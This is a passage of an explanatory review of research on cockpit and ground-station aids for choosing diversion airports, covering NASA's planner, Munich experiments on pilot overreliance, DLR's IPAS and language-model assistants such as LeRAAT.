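- Thirteen plays covered events such as a medical emergency. Calling one started the planner with weights preset for that event. It also opened a checklist that showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.
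- A table gave each recommended airport's value for every factor, in familiar units such as nautical miles where possible.
- Sliders showed the weight of each factor. The operator could move them and run the search again.

In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. An operator who saw this in the table and cared more about landing sooner could raise the weight of arrival time and see whether Denver moved up.

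NASA counts the sliders as communication in both directions, since the planner shows its priorities and the operator can change them. But the sliders convey very little, and an operator can't use them to enter the fact that the trauma centre near Cheyenne is full. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024) describes a cockpit assistant that instead lets the pilot state a broad goal, such as passenger comfort or airline profitability. Stating a goal is quicker than setting weights, but the software then has to work out what the goal implies for each factor.

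Moving a slider changes a setting for one search. The preset weights are part of the stored play, and the risk model is written in code. Brandt and colleagues describe no way for operators to save new preset weights.

### Two airports and three factors

A simple way to turn factor scores into a ranking is a weighted sum. With *n* factors, the overall score of airport *a* is

*S*(*a*) = [*w*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*a*)] / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

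Here *s*ᵢ(*a*) is the airport's score on factor *i*, from 0 for worst to 1 for best, and *w*ᵢ is that factor's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1. The ACFP may calculate its scores differently, but the same problems can arise with any method that lets a good score on one factor offset a bad score on another.

Suppose a passenger is ill and the choice is between two invented airports, Alder and Birch. The play gives medical care three times the weight of the other factors.

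| Factor | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Arrival time | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Runway | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Overall score | | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Alder ranks first when the runway's weight is 1. If the operator raises the weight to 3, Alder's score falls to 0.59 and Birch's rises to 0.69. The two airports tie when the weight is 2.

The operator now knows that Alder ranks first only if the runway counts for less than twice as much as arrival time. An operator who is sure the runway's weight is below that threshold can stop adjusting. If Alder had ranked first at every reasonable weight, there would have been no need to debate priorities.

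Moving the sliders changes the weights but cannot show whether the scores are correct. If Alder's hospital is full and its medical score should be 0.1, Alder's true total is 0.26, but the operator has to learn that the hospital is full from another source, such as a radio call.

The weighted sum can also hide an unacceptable value. Suppose Alder's runway score of 0.2 stands for 1,700 metres, and the aircraft needs 1,900 metres to stop. Alder is unusable, but it comes first because its medical care score makes up for its runway score. Even with a runway score of 0, it would lead by 0.70 to 0.60. Raising the runway's weight would push Alder down, but it would also penalise airports whose runways are adequate but not especially long. A better remedy is a limit that removes unusable airports before the planner adds up the scores. Showing actual values also helps, because a dispatcher can compare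 1,700 metres with the 1,900 the aircraft needs.

The ACFP has some protection against this because its risk estimate includes runway length. But risk also has a slider, so how much it affects the ranking depends on the weights.

NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) described a later design that let users set separate thresholds for dimensions such as risk, delay and fuel. These thresholds help determine whether the software carries out a solution and informs the operator, carries it out unless the operator objects, offers a choice, or leaves the task to the operator. A route that saves time but uses too much fuel could therefore still require a human decision. The thresholds limit the software's authority but do not necessarily remove a bad option from the list.

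### Six operators at a ground station

Brandt and colleagues tested the teaming interface with four airline dispatchers and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the interface and one without, in varying order. They monitored up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions per scenario, for reasons such as a fire, an open cargo door or a sick passenger.

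Both versions used the same planner and listed its recommendations in ranked order. The version without the teaming interface lacked the factor table, the sliders and the electronic checklist. Participants rated each version on nine-point scales. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017) timed flight plan changes and used cameras to record where participants looked. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect.

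| Measure | With interface | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Confidence in the recommended diversions | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Confidence in the diversions they chose | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | .026 |
| Time spent looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | .009 |
| The same, when nobody moved a slider | 41.9 s | 27.5 s | .08 |

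Participants rated the recommendations more acceptable with the interface, but with only six people the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that they became more confident in their own choices. All six preferred the interface overall, and their workload ratings during the scenarios were lower with it.

They also took about 37 seconds longer to send each revised flight plan. The researchers later said this happened even when operators left the recommendations unadjusted. However, the figures Strybel and colleagues give for those cases measure time spent looking at the planner, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Reading a table of reasons plausibly takes time whether or not the reader changes anything. The extra time could be worthwhile for a weather diversion but dangerous in a fire, unless it leads to a better choice of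 airport. Strybel and colleagues asked whether it had led to better choices, but had no answer.

Participants spent less time looking at other displays, such as flight instruments and airport charts. The average fell from 15.5 to 9.6 seconds per change, a difference that was also just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because an operator might find evidence on those displays that the planner is wrong.

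Five of the six operators changed the weight of distance during a lavatory fire. In three other events, only one or two operators adjusted anything. The lavatory result suggests that the preset weights did not suit that emergency. Designers could use such records to find presets that need changing, so that the next operator would not have to make the same correction during a fire.

Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, called the small study a proof-of-concept demonstration and saw potential disadvantages as well as advantages. Brandt and colleagues' slides list problems, including that operators did not always understand what a play was for and that the interface gave them little room to suggest alternatives.

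### The same tools in the cockpit

NASA next put the tools on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three scenarios with the teaming interface and three without it, handling events that ranged from minor to severe. Researchers recorded how long the pilots took to deal with each event, where they looked and how they used the sliders. The pilots also filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how well they understood the situation.

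Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots clearly preferred the interface, but it made no difference to their ratings of workload, trust or understanding of the situation, and almost none to the time they took. This does not necessarily contradict the ground study, because the timings covered different tasks. In the cockpit, the electronic checklist also saved pilots from searching through a paper manual. They spent 10 per cent of the time on documents with the interface and 18 per cent without it.

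Five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, and two did so in only one scenario. They had little training with the tool, so this may change with practice. But it also suggests that an aid should work well for people who never adjust its weights. (One complaint concerned inspection more than adjustment. The tablet's map did not show storms, so some pilots wondered why a recommended route avoided what looked like clear sky.)

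Pilots were more willing to reject the planner's advice when the event was severe. In the severe scenarios, four of the twelve pilots took the top recommendation with the interface, compared with six without it. Four rejected every recommendation with the interface, and three did without it. These pilots were clearly not following the planner blindly, but it is unclear from these counts whether they were right to reject its advice.

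### Was the extra confidence warranted?

The same planner produced the recommendations in both versions of the ground station, so its advice was no better in the version that made operators more confident. Their extra confidence was warranted only if the table and sliders helped them make better choices. These tools may have done so, particularly in the lavatory fire, but neither the ground study nor the tablet study reports comparing the chosen airports with an independent judgement of the best one. Neither describes planting wrong recommendations.

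Sadler and colleagues' earlier experiment has the same gap. Twelve pilots used the ACFP to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. In some scenarios the planner gave only its recommendation and basic facts about the runway. In others it also gave the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, with or without the reasons for that estimate. The pilots could always look up the underlying data.

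Pilots trusted the recommendations least when they were bare and most when they came with reasons. They checked the airport weather or approach charts for 62 to 65 per cent of the bare recommendations, but for only 28 to 44 per cent when they also saw the probability estimate, and adding the reasons made little further difference. The experiment could not show whether the pilots checked too little, because every recommendation was the best option according to the planner's own algorithm. Pilots followed 73 to 95 per cent of the recommendations, depending on the condition, and the amount of explanation had no significant effect on this.

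The experiments do not support Battiste and colleagues' claim that the teaming features increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. The tablet study found no difference in trust.

A proper test would begin with a panel of pilots and dispatchers choosing the best airports for each scenario without seeing the planner's scores. The researchers would then introduce errors that call for different responses. Operators could correct an unsuitable preset weight with the sliders. They could catch an old weather report by comparing it with the current airport broadcast. If the airport's fire crew were unavailable and the planner had no such factor, they could learn this only from outside the system. An interface might help operators fix the first error but make the last one harder to catch by giving them more to read on the screen.

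Wrong recommendations also have to be rare, or participants will learn to expect them. Six operators making six diversions each would produce 36 decisions with each interface. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, fewer than two of those decisions would involve a bad one, too few to compare the interfaces. A more practical design would give many participants a run of good recommendations and then a single bad one, much as Pritchett did with her faulty planner. Separate groups could use the table alone, the sliders alone or both.

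The researchers would need to record how often each group accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones, how long it took to decide, and where it sent the aircraft after a rejection. Participants should also rate their confidence after each decision, before learning the outcome. If the interface produces appropriate confidence, these ratings should be lower when the planner is wrong, even among participants who follow it.

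## Diversion aids from Munich and the German Aerospace Center

Researchers at LMU Munich and fortiss, a research institute in the same city, tested deliberately poor diversion advice with 32 professional pilots and published the study in 2024. NASA's reports on its diversion planner describe no such test. The Munich researchers had interviewed pilots first and had come to doubt that a diversion aid should mainly recommend an airport. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took the more usual approach with its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which rates airports. Much of the work on that system has gone into explaining the ratings to pilots.

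### What pilots asked for

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. All four were open to artificial intelligence (AI) in the cockpit as long as it did not become a burden. They worried most about situations too complicated for the software, in which a busy pilot would have to dismiss unsuitable alerts or type in missing facts. They talked less about trust, but they wanted reasons when a suggestion differed from what they expected. One recalled engineers who planned to stop an aircraft from entering forbidden airspace. He wanted a warning instead, because the mission might lie inside that airspace.

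For their next study, *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed seven airline pilots and one test pilot. Each described a difficult diversion and then watched a demonstration of two prototypes on a video call.

One prototype, Global Suggestions, ranked airports. The pilot first chose criteria such as flight time, runway length or distance to a hospital, put them in order of importance and set an acceptable range for each. To save time, the software proposed values that suited the emergency. The other prototype, Local Hints, did not rank airports but stayed on the screen throughout the flight and marked facts that needed attention, such as a storm on the way to an airport. Such continuous support gives pilots relevant facts and limits before they have any decision to make.

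Five pilots preferred the ranking, two preferred the hints, and five would have liked a combination. These preferences are weak evidence, because none of the pilots had used either prototype and four saw hardly any difference in what the two did. The pilots' accounts of their own diversions are more informative. The pilots start preparing long before an emergency, by carrying extra fuel when they expect bad weather and by checking during the flight that their plan B still works. One pilot found his destination, Hamburg, closed and avoided Hanover, his planned alternate, because much of Hamburg's traffic might be heading there too. The researchers later built an experiment around this case.

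### Appropriation, and what it would have meant on the A310

Zhang and colleagues also asked the eight pilots what they would do if the airport that looked best was in a new no-fly zone missing from the software's data. Some said they could not use such a system, and one said that checking it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. But six said they would double-check the software's output, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it.

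The researchers turned to appropriation, a term they took from Alan Dix for using a technology in ways its designers did not plan. They accept that any diversion aid will be brittle on its own. Pilots can do little with a finished answer except accept or reject it. But if the aid supplies smaller pieces of information and lets pilots steer it, they can still use the sound pieces in a situation the designers missed, so the crew and the aid together can be resilient.

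Transparency, directability and continuous support are supposed to make this possible. Transparency shows pilots the basis for an evaluation, and directability lets them change it, for example by editing a criterion or hiding an airport. Continuous support lets them get to know the aid on ordinary flights. One pilot, who had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, doubted that crews would be open to a tool they encountered only during diversions.

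The A310 that ran out of fuel near Vienna is an awkward case for this argument. Its crew put the computer's fuel prediction to a use for which, by Airbus's account, nobody had designed it. That was appropriation in the plainest sense. Breaking advice into smaller pieces does not remove the question of whether to believe it. The pilots no longer have to ask whether Vienna is the right airport, but they do have to ask whether 2.6 tonnes is the right figure. The figure is easier to check, provided that the display states what it includes. (Zhang and colleagues mention the same flight, but as an example of economic goals leading a captain past the nearest airport.)

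### Four versions of one aid

For Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, the researchers turned the two prototypes into a working mock-up on a tablet. It had a map, a table of surrounding airports and a box with the raw data for the selected airport. The table listed runway, weather and operational information, along with the flying time to each airport and the fuel left on arrival. The mock-up came in four versions:

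| Version | During normal flight | After the pilot selects an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table, with no highlights or ranking |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table ranked by the software, up to three recommended airports, highlights, editable criteria |
| Continuous support | Map and table, with highlights for general constraints | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no ranking |
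| Both | As in continuous support | As in recommendations |

A yellow highlight marked a criterion that an airport only just met, and a red one marked a criterion that it failed. In the recommendation version, each column was headed by its criterion, so the highlights explained the ranking by showing where an airport fell short. The continuous support version had no ranking, so the highlights only drew attention to possible problems. A crosswind of 16 knots might have no highlight in normal flight but get one after an engine failure, with a black border to show that the highlight was new.

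The recommendations came from a weighted-sum formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Failing a criterion lowered an airport's score far more than exceeding it raised the score. To see what happens when a pilot edits a criterion, suppose an airport gains one point for every knot of crosswind below a 10-knot limit and loses five for every knot above it. Cedar, an invented airport, has 14 knots of crosswind and 30 points from its other criteria. Dune, also invented, has 5 knots of crosswind and 12 points from its other criteria.

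| Crosswind limit | Cedar | Dune | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 30 − 20 = 10 | 12 + 5 = 17 | Dune |
| 15 knots | 30 + 1 = 31 | 12 + 10 = 22 | Cedar |

The pilot's edit also turns Cedar's red highlight yellow. The edit changes what counts as acceptable, which is closer to how pilots talk about limits than changing how much a factor counts, as NASA's sliders did. In both cases the pilot changes a setting for one decision and does not change the formula.

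The formula was tuned by hand, without machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that it has so many criteria that pilots would find it as hard to trace as a neural network, which is plausible for a pilot in a hurry. But the formula has no training data and makes the same kind of mistake every time, so we can learn little from the experiment about errors that only trained models make.

### Three flights and a missing factor

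The researchers assigned eight pilots to each version. Thirty of the 32 were first officers, and the median pilot had 2,500 flight hours and had made one or two real diversions. Each flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, thought aloud, and announced where to divert without having to fly there. Before the experiment, four other pilots had discussed the scenarios so that the researchers could learn what professionals would choose and why.

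The first flight lost an engine while climbing out of Geneva towards London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice meant to establish trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots diverted there.

On the second flight, from Tenerife to Munich, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. The aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to disagree, because the four advisers had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. Fourteen pilots said they would normally favour Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and 31 of the 32 chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI. This scenario therefore gives no evidence about how pilots treat advice they dislike.

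The third flight was based on the Hamburg story. About an hour before landing, the pilot learned that a power failure had closed Hamburg. The aid ranked Hanover first, which is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground connections to it. But the formula had no criterion for traffic, and in the real event so many aircraft had diverted to Hanover that it ran out of room. Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig were on the way and all usable, but the researchers gave them slightly worse weather so that Hanover would look better at first glance.

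The researchers counted a choice of Hanover as overreliance if the pilot had not considered traffic. Pilots who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was filling up. The researchers had told every participant that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. If knowing this general rule were enough to prevent overreliance, the experiment should have found little of it.

### What the four groups did

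The table gives the number of pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic and the average time saved in the engine failure. The *p* values compare each version with the baseline.

| Version | Overreliance on the Hamburg flight | *p* | Time saved in the engine failure | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | | | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | .02 | 85 s | .066 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | .14 | 99 s | .025 |
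| Both | 3 of 8 | .28 | 119 s | .006 |

Recommendations raised overreliance sixfold, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test was one-sided because the researchers expected AI to make matters worse. After correction for running three such tests, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

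The results for Berlin are clearer. Seven of the eight pilots with the baseline chose it, and none of the eight with recommendations did. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 700 experiments. This comparison was chosen after the fact because it is striking, but the ranking almost certainly moved pilots away from an airport they would otherwise have chosen.

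Evidence that continuous support protects pilots is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the baseline. Even if recommendations alone and the combined version were equally risky, two groups of eight would show a gap at least as large as six versus three about 31 per cent of the time. Every version with AI also did worse on this flight than the plain table.

The colours in continuous support may have misled pilots. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking action of "medium to good", and the software marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table either didn't mention the braking action or noted it and dismissed it. Many of those with highlights also considered it harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said the red had made her look at Hanover although she knew the braking was fine.

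On a real flight, some of these pilots would probably have discovered their mistake as soon as a controller told them about the queue at Hanover. They would have lost time and fuel, and perhaps one or two alternatives. A second pilot might also have thought of the traffic. The experiment tested whether one pilot would think of it unprompted, which is a fair way to measure the aid's influence but doesn't show how the flight would have ended.

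### Where the time went

All three versions with AI sped up decisions after the engine failure, with no significant differences between them. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (*p* = .073). Zhang and colleagues call this significant at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. Decision times hardly differed on the Hamburg flight, where nobody was in a hurry.

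Surprisingly, recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support, although they gave pilots a finished answer. The pilots' spoken thoughts suggest why. Over the sea, five of the eight with continuous support used a plan they had made before anyone fell ill. Six of the eight with the combined version took the recommendation of Casablanca as confirming what they already thought. Pilots with recommendations alone tended to start from the suggested airport and look for objections to it, which took time.

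Zhang and colleagues call the first way of working forward reasoning, from the facts to a choice, and the second backward reasoning, from a proposed choice to the facts that might support it. Forward reasoning also seems to have helped on the Hamburg flight. Three pilots in the recommendation group ignored the ranking and thought for themselves, and two of them were the only pilots in the group who considered traffic. This fits the conjecture from the Ohio and Delft experiments that working out part of the answer protects pilots from bad advice. But the evidence is only two pilots, and those who would have considered traffic anyway may have been more inclined to ignore a ranking.

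Pilots' preparation did not always help in the emergency. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and the list of nearby airports had changed. On the Hamburg flight, most had prepared for something urgent but needed a quite different kind of airport.

The design favours continuous support in two ways. The clock started when pilots called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so time spent studying the table before then was not counted. The baseline and recommendation groups also had no table during normal flight, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the table earlier, with the highlights adding little. A fifth group with a plain table throughout the flight would have separated these effects. Each scenario also began a couple of minutes before the trouble, with a pilot who had come to take part in a study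 about diversions, and a crew on its fourth uneventful leg of the day may look at the table less.

### Did pilots edit the criteria?

They did, though not often. Zhang and colleagues recorded five cases of what they call negotiation, out of 48 decisions with editable recommendations. Two were in the heart attack scenario, three were on the Hamburg flight, and none followed the engine failure, when pilots agreed with the aid. (The real number may be higher, since the count of strategies relied mainly on what pilots said aloud.)

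Some pilots edited a criterion because they disagreed with its preset value. Others were surprised that the aid had not recommended their favourite airport, and removed or relaxed criteria until it did. They then took the new recommendation as confirmation of their choice, which is close to circular. The exercise still has some value because it shows the pilot which limit kept the airport from being recommended. The pilot can relax that limit if it is a matter of comfort, but if it is the length of runway needed to stop, the new recommendation is no evidence that the airport is suitable.

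One pilot used the editing screen but could not get the aid to recommend the airport he preferred, which made him reconsider. His case is the experiment's best argument for letting pilots edit the aid. Without the editing screen, he might have dismissed the recommendation, as Zhang and colleagues suggest pilots do when they can only accept or reject one.

Pilots could not have fixed the planted flaw by relaxing or tightening limits, because the table had no column for traffic. One participant proposed an empty column for pilots to fill in themselves, which serves the idea of appropriation better than any other suggestion in the paper. A pilot could enter "Hanover: full" and the software would take it into account. But the pilot would first have to think of traffic, and six of the eight pilots in that participant's group did not.

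### What the pilots wanted to know

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the aid's greatest value was a quick overview of information they now collect from several places. Even the baseline provided this overview. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while eleven rejected them or found them no help. All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

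Seventeen pilots asked what the aid's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for damage to the aircraft. Only four asked how the aid weighted the criteria, and three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Much research on explainable AI concentrates on questions like these last two, about how a model reached its answer.

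Definitions are also easy to provide. A designer can label a column of fuel figures as assuming a normal configuration, and can remove the figures when that assumption fails.

### The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System

DLR has been developing its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) since 2021. The system evaluates alternate airports in an emergency, such as a fire in the cargo hold, and helps with the first steps of FOR-DEC. In interviews for *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System* (Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, 2023), pilots feared that they might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort.

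Würfel and Flemisch (2024), in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*, describe how the team designed the explanations with pilots:

1. Airline pilots, engineers and psychologists described how crews make decisions in flight and what information they need.
2. Pilots tried a simple click-through model and thought aloud. The researchers supplied its "AI" results themselves, so they could study explanations before they had a working algorithm.
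3. From this study, Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies (2024), in *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit*, derived four requirements for the cues that help pilots interpret a result.
4. The team built a demonstrator into an Airbus A321 simulator in Brunswick, and seven airline pilots used it in five emergencies.

The central idea is that pilots can explain a result to themselves without understanding the algorithm. The screen shows excerpts from the calculation, such as an airport's rating on a particular factor, and pilots combine these with what they know about flying. This agrees well with the Munich interviews, in which pilots cared about the reasons for an evaluation and none asked how the system worked.

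The seven pilots found the tool helpful for choosing an airport and said it made them consider more options and factors. They generally understood the information from the AI, but some explanations failed in the simulator. Small green and red arrows showed whether a factor mattered more or less to the AI. Some pilots read them as forecasts, so a red arrow beside the weather could have looked like a warning that the weather was getting worse. Some also took red text to mean that a value was outside a limit, while others thought it meant only that the AI considered the value bad.

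A misreading like this can do more harm than giving no explanation, because the pilot believes something false about the airport and has no reason to check. The Munich pilots had a similar difficulty with the wet runway at Berlin. Red traditionally means danger in a cockpit, so designers should reserve it for values that rule an airport out.

Würfel and Flemisch's study was good at finding such faults, which a handful of users can reveal. It could not show that the explanations improved decisions because it had no comparison group without them. They said the next step was to run experiments comparing decisions made with and without the tool. They also noticed by chance that two pilots who used IPAS together seemed to collaborate better, and wanted to test this properly. This is worth testing because the Munich experiment and most of DLR's work on diversions studied pilots one at a time.

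*Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) similarly reports that pilots liked the wider analysis of options, the collected information and the structure that IPAS gave to a decision. Djartov and Würfel planned studies with more participants. Ternus's master's thesis (2024) extended the system from emergencies to normal flight, which brings it closer to the Munich group's continuous support.

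Another line of work would make the model easier to read. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares neural networks with learning classifier systems, which store what they learn as rules, on 7,140 emergency decisions that the researchers generated from a survey of professional pilots. A model trained on these decisions reproduces pilots' airport preferences. If pilots share a bias, such as one against diverting to Africa, which some of the Munich participants considered common and unwarranted, someone could at least find it in the rules.

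### A virtual co-pilot and the end of LOKI

The Munich pilots had asked whether the figures allow for damage to the aircraft, and DLR's virtual co-pilot project took up that question. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, a paper by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz for the 2025 German aerospace congress, describes a map of European airports on which the pilot selects a failure of the flaps, hydraulics or flight controls. The software then calculates the stopping margin using the manufacturer's handbook methods for that failure. Pilots can filter airports by criteria such as wind, distance and fuel on arrival, and see how many runways meet each one.

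The prototype also ranks airports by how close each is to an imaginary airport with the best value on every factor, and how far it is from one with the worst. Five factors count equally: stopping margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they are hard to justify because crosswind matters much more than usual when the rudder is jammed, which is one of the failures in the study. With a jammed rudder, the aircraft may not land in a crosswind above 15 knots.

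Fourteen pilots took part by video conference. They rated the prototype favourably overall but valued some functions more than others, and their comments suggested that designers should distinguish between short-range and long-range flights. The pilots could not use the software on their own computers, and the failures were not urgent. The ratings are useful to the developers but are weak evidence of how quickly or how well pilots would choose an airport in an emergency.

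Red has two meanings in this prototype too. On the runway display, it marks a runway as unsuitable, and the pilot can point at the runway to see why. In the airport comparison view, a red bar means only that an airport is worse than another on one factor. Seven pilots in Brunswick had already shown that these meanings are easy to confuse.

IPAS was also the cockpit part of LOKI, a DLR project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation that began in April 2022, according to Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues (2024), in *LOKI*. DLR's summary of the results, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), reports a measured gain in capacity for the project's digital air traffic controller but gives no figures for pilots who used IPAS. The cockpit work produced a demonstrator and a set of recommendations.

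The main recommendation is to give people clear information about what an AI system can and cannot do, suitable training and a gradual introduction to new functions, because performance alone does not create trust. This is sensible, but the Munich experiment shows that general information about limits may achieve little. Participants knew that the AI ignored anything outside the table, yet most of the recommendation group still followed its advice to divert to Hanover. A specific notice beside the recommendation, such as "traffic not considered", might work better.

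In autumn 2025, DLR's Institute of Flight Guidance had 21 commercial pilots test a digital assistant called AIR-DA in its cockpit simulator (DLR, 2025). CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that each pilot flew three situations both with and without the assistant, and that one aim was to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. This comparison is a good way to measure workload and awareness. But as with NASA's planner, only situations in which the assistant is wrong could show whether that trust is deserved.

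### Explaining a recommendation or helping with the steps before it

An explanation shown with a recommendation can help a pilot who distrusts good advice, and it can expose bad advice if the fault lies in something the explanation mentions. The highlights in the Munich aid gave an accurate but limited explanation of the ranking. They could not reveal that Hanover was full, because they drew on the same table as the recommendation. Explanations from any aid with a missing input have this limit. None of these studies compared the same recommendation with and without an explanation, so they do not show how much the explanations helped. NASA's earlier experiment did make that comparison, but it included no bad advice.

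An aid that helps with the earlier steps gives pilots time to notice what the table lacks, since they look at the airports before anyone proposes one. It also suits the way crews already prepare and gives them practice using it. However, it adds another display to watch on every flight, and six of the Munich participants found the amount of information overwhelming. Bias is also still possible, as with the red highlight at Berlin.

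The two approaches can work together, and the order seems to matter. Several Munich pilots suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after they had made up their own minds. One captain said the same applies between colleagues. If he names his favourite airport first, the first officer will probably agree, and the crew loses a second opinion. Zhang and colleagues note that making people decide first has reduced overreliance in experiments outside aviation, but that the participants disliked it. The participants also got no help while they were deciding, which continuous support could provide.

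Nobody in Munich or at DLR has yet reported a test of this arrangement. The step would be a small burden in a case like Hamburg, where the crew had an hour. Pilots should be able to skip it after an engine failure or during a fire, but those most likely to skip it would have the least time to notice that the recommendation is wrong.

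## Language-model assistants in the cockpit

The Munich aid had no column for traffic, so a pilot could not enter that Hanover was full. With an assistant built on a language model, the pilot can state this in an ordinary sentence. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Pilots can also ask the assistant about a warning light in their own words. An airline can change how it answers by editing a page of written instructions, but finding out what else the edit has changed takes far more work.

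### From a warning to advice

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe an assistant that their team at Stanford University built for an Airbus A320neo in a flight simulator. It works as follows:

1. The assistant stays in the background until the pilot asks a question or the aircraft gives a master warning or caution.
2. It collects flight data, such as the autopilot's state, and the text messages that the aircraft displays about the fault.
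3. It looks up nearby runways and their weather, and searches the aircraft's manuals for the ten passages that best match the situation.
4. It joins the data, the passages and any question from the pilot into one long text, along with a standing set of written instructions (the system prompt). LeRAAT's instructions ask for concise answers.
5. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, continues this text with advice, which appears in a window in the cockpit. The pilot can then ask follow-up questions.

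The search through the manuals is the retrieval part of retrieval-augmented generation. Before the flight, software cuts the manuals into short, overlapping passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way. A common measure of how well a question *q* matches a passage *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

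similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Suppose the A310's crew had asked how far they could fly with the landing gear down. Real lists contain many numbers, but two are enough for an example. The question might become (0.8, 0.6), the manual's chapter on flight with the gear down (0.6, 0.8), and a page on ordinary fuel planning (1, 0). The chapter scores 0.96 and the page 0.80, so the chapter ranks first. The crew might have seen the ban on using the computer's fuel predictions within seconds. The captain might still have dismissed it, as he did when his co-pilot began reading the chapter aloud.

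A passage about another aircraft type, or from an old edition of the manual, can get as high a match score as one that applies.

### Documents, instructions and weights

| Part | Example of a change | Who can usually make it | What a crew could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Load the manual of another aircraft type | The airline or the assistant's developer | The retrieved passages |
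| Written instructions | Ask for the action first and the reason second | The airline or the assistant's developer | The wording, and any reasons in the answer |
| Weights | Train the model further on accident reports | The model's maker | Almost nothing |

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model acquired in training and uses to calculate its answers. Changing them is like rewriting an older aid's code, while changing documents or instructions is more like changing that aid's rules and needs no programming.

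Schlichting and colleagues designed LeRAAT so that developers can swap the manuals, or the whole language model, without rebuilding the rest of the system. SFTE, a flight-test society, applies the same technique to its library of safety papers. Its *Safety Committee announces Paper Database Search Tool* describes the advantage as connecting a model to a particular database without retraining it. Swapping the model may change every answer, even though the manuals and instructions stay the same.

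The retrieved passage is the most useful thing for a crew to inspect, because the pilot can compare it with the advice. Schlichting and colleagues describe a window for the answer but no display of the passages it draws on. The reasons in an answer are quicker to read, but the same model writes them, and they may not match the calculation that produced the advice. Researchers can find some meaningful patterns in that calculation, but no pilot could use them during an engine fire.

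### Trials in a simulator and a Learjet

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two simulated emergencies. On a flight from Miami to San Francisco, it identified a possible fuel leak and ranked airports for a diversion. When two hydraulic pumps failed on approach to Seattle, it advised the pilot to go ahead and land because more systems might fail with time. The pilots particularly valued the comparison of nearby airports. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing, and wanted it to consider notices about closures and hazards.

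Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the emergency sooner. This evidence is anecdotal, since the study had three pilots and no comparison group. Speed is also a useful measure only if the advice is right, because a pilot can follow bad advice quickly too.

The same Stanford laboratory then tested an assistant in flight with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an iPad that searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds, but does not name the language model. The team used a full-motion simulator at Stanford for rare and cascading failures too dangerous to stage in flight. Twenty-four pilots, whom FlightGlobal identifies as students at the school, flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios designed for the study, once without the assistant and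 once with it. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures.

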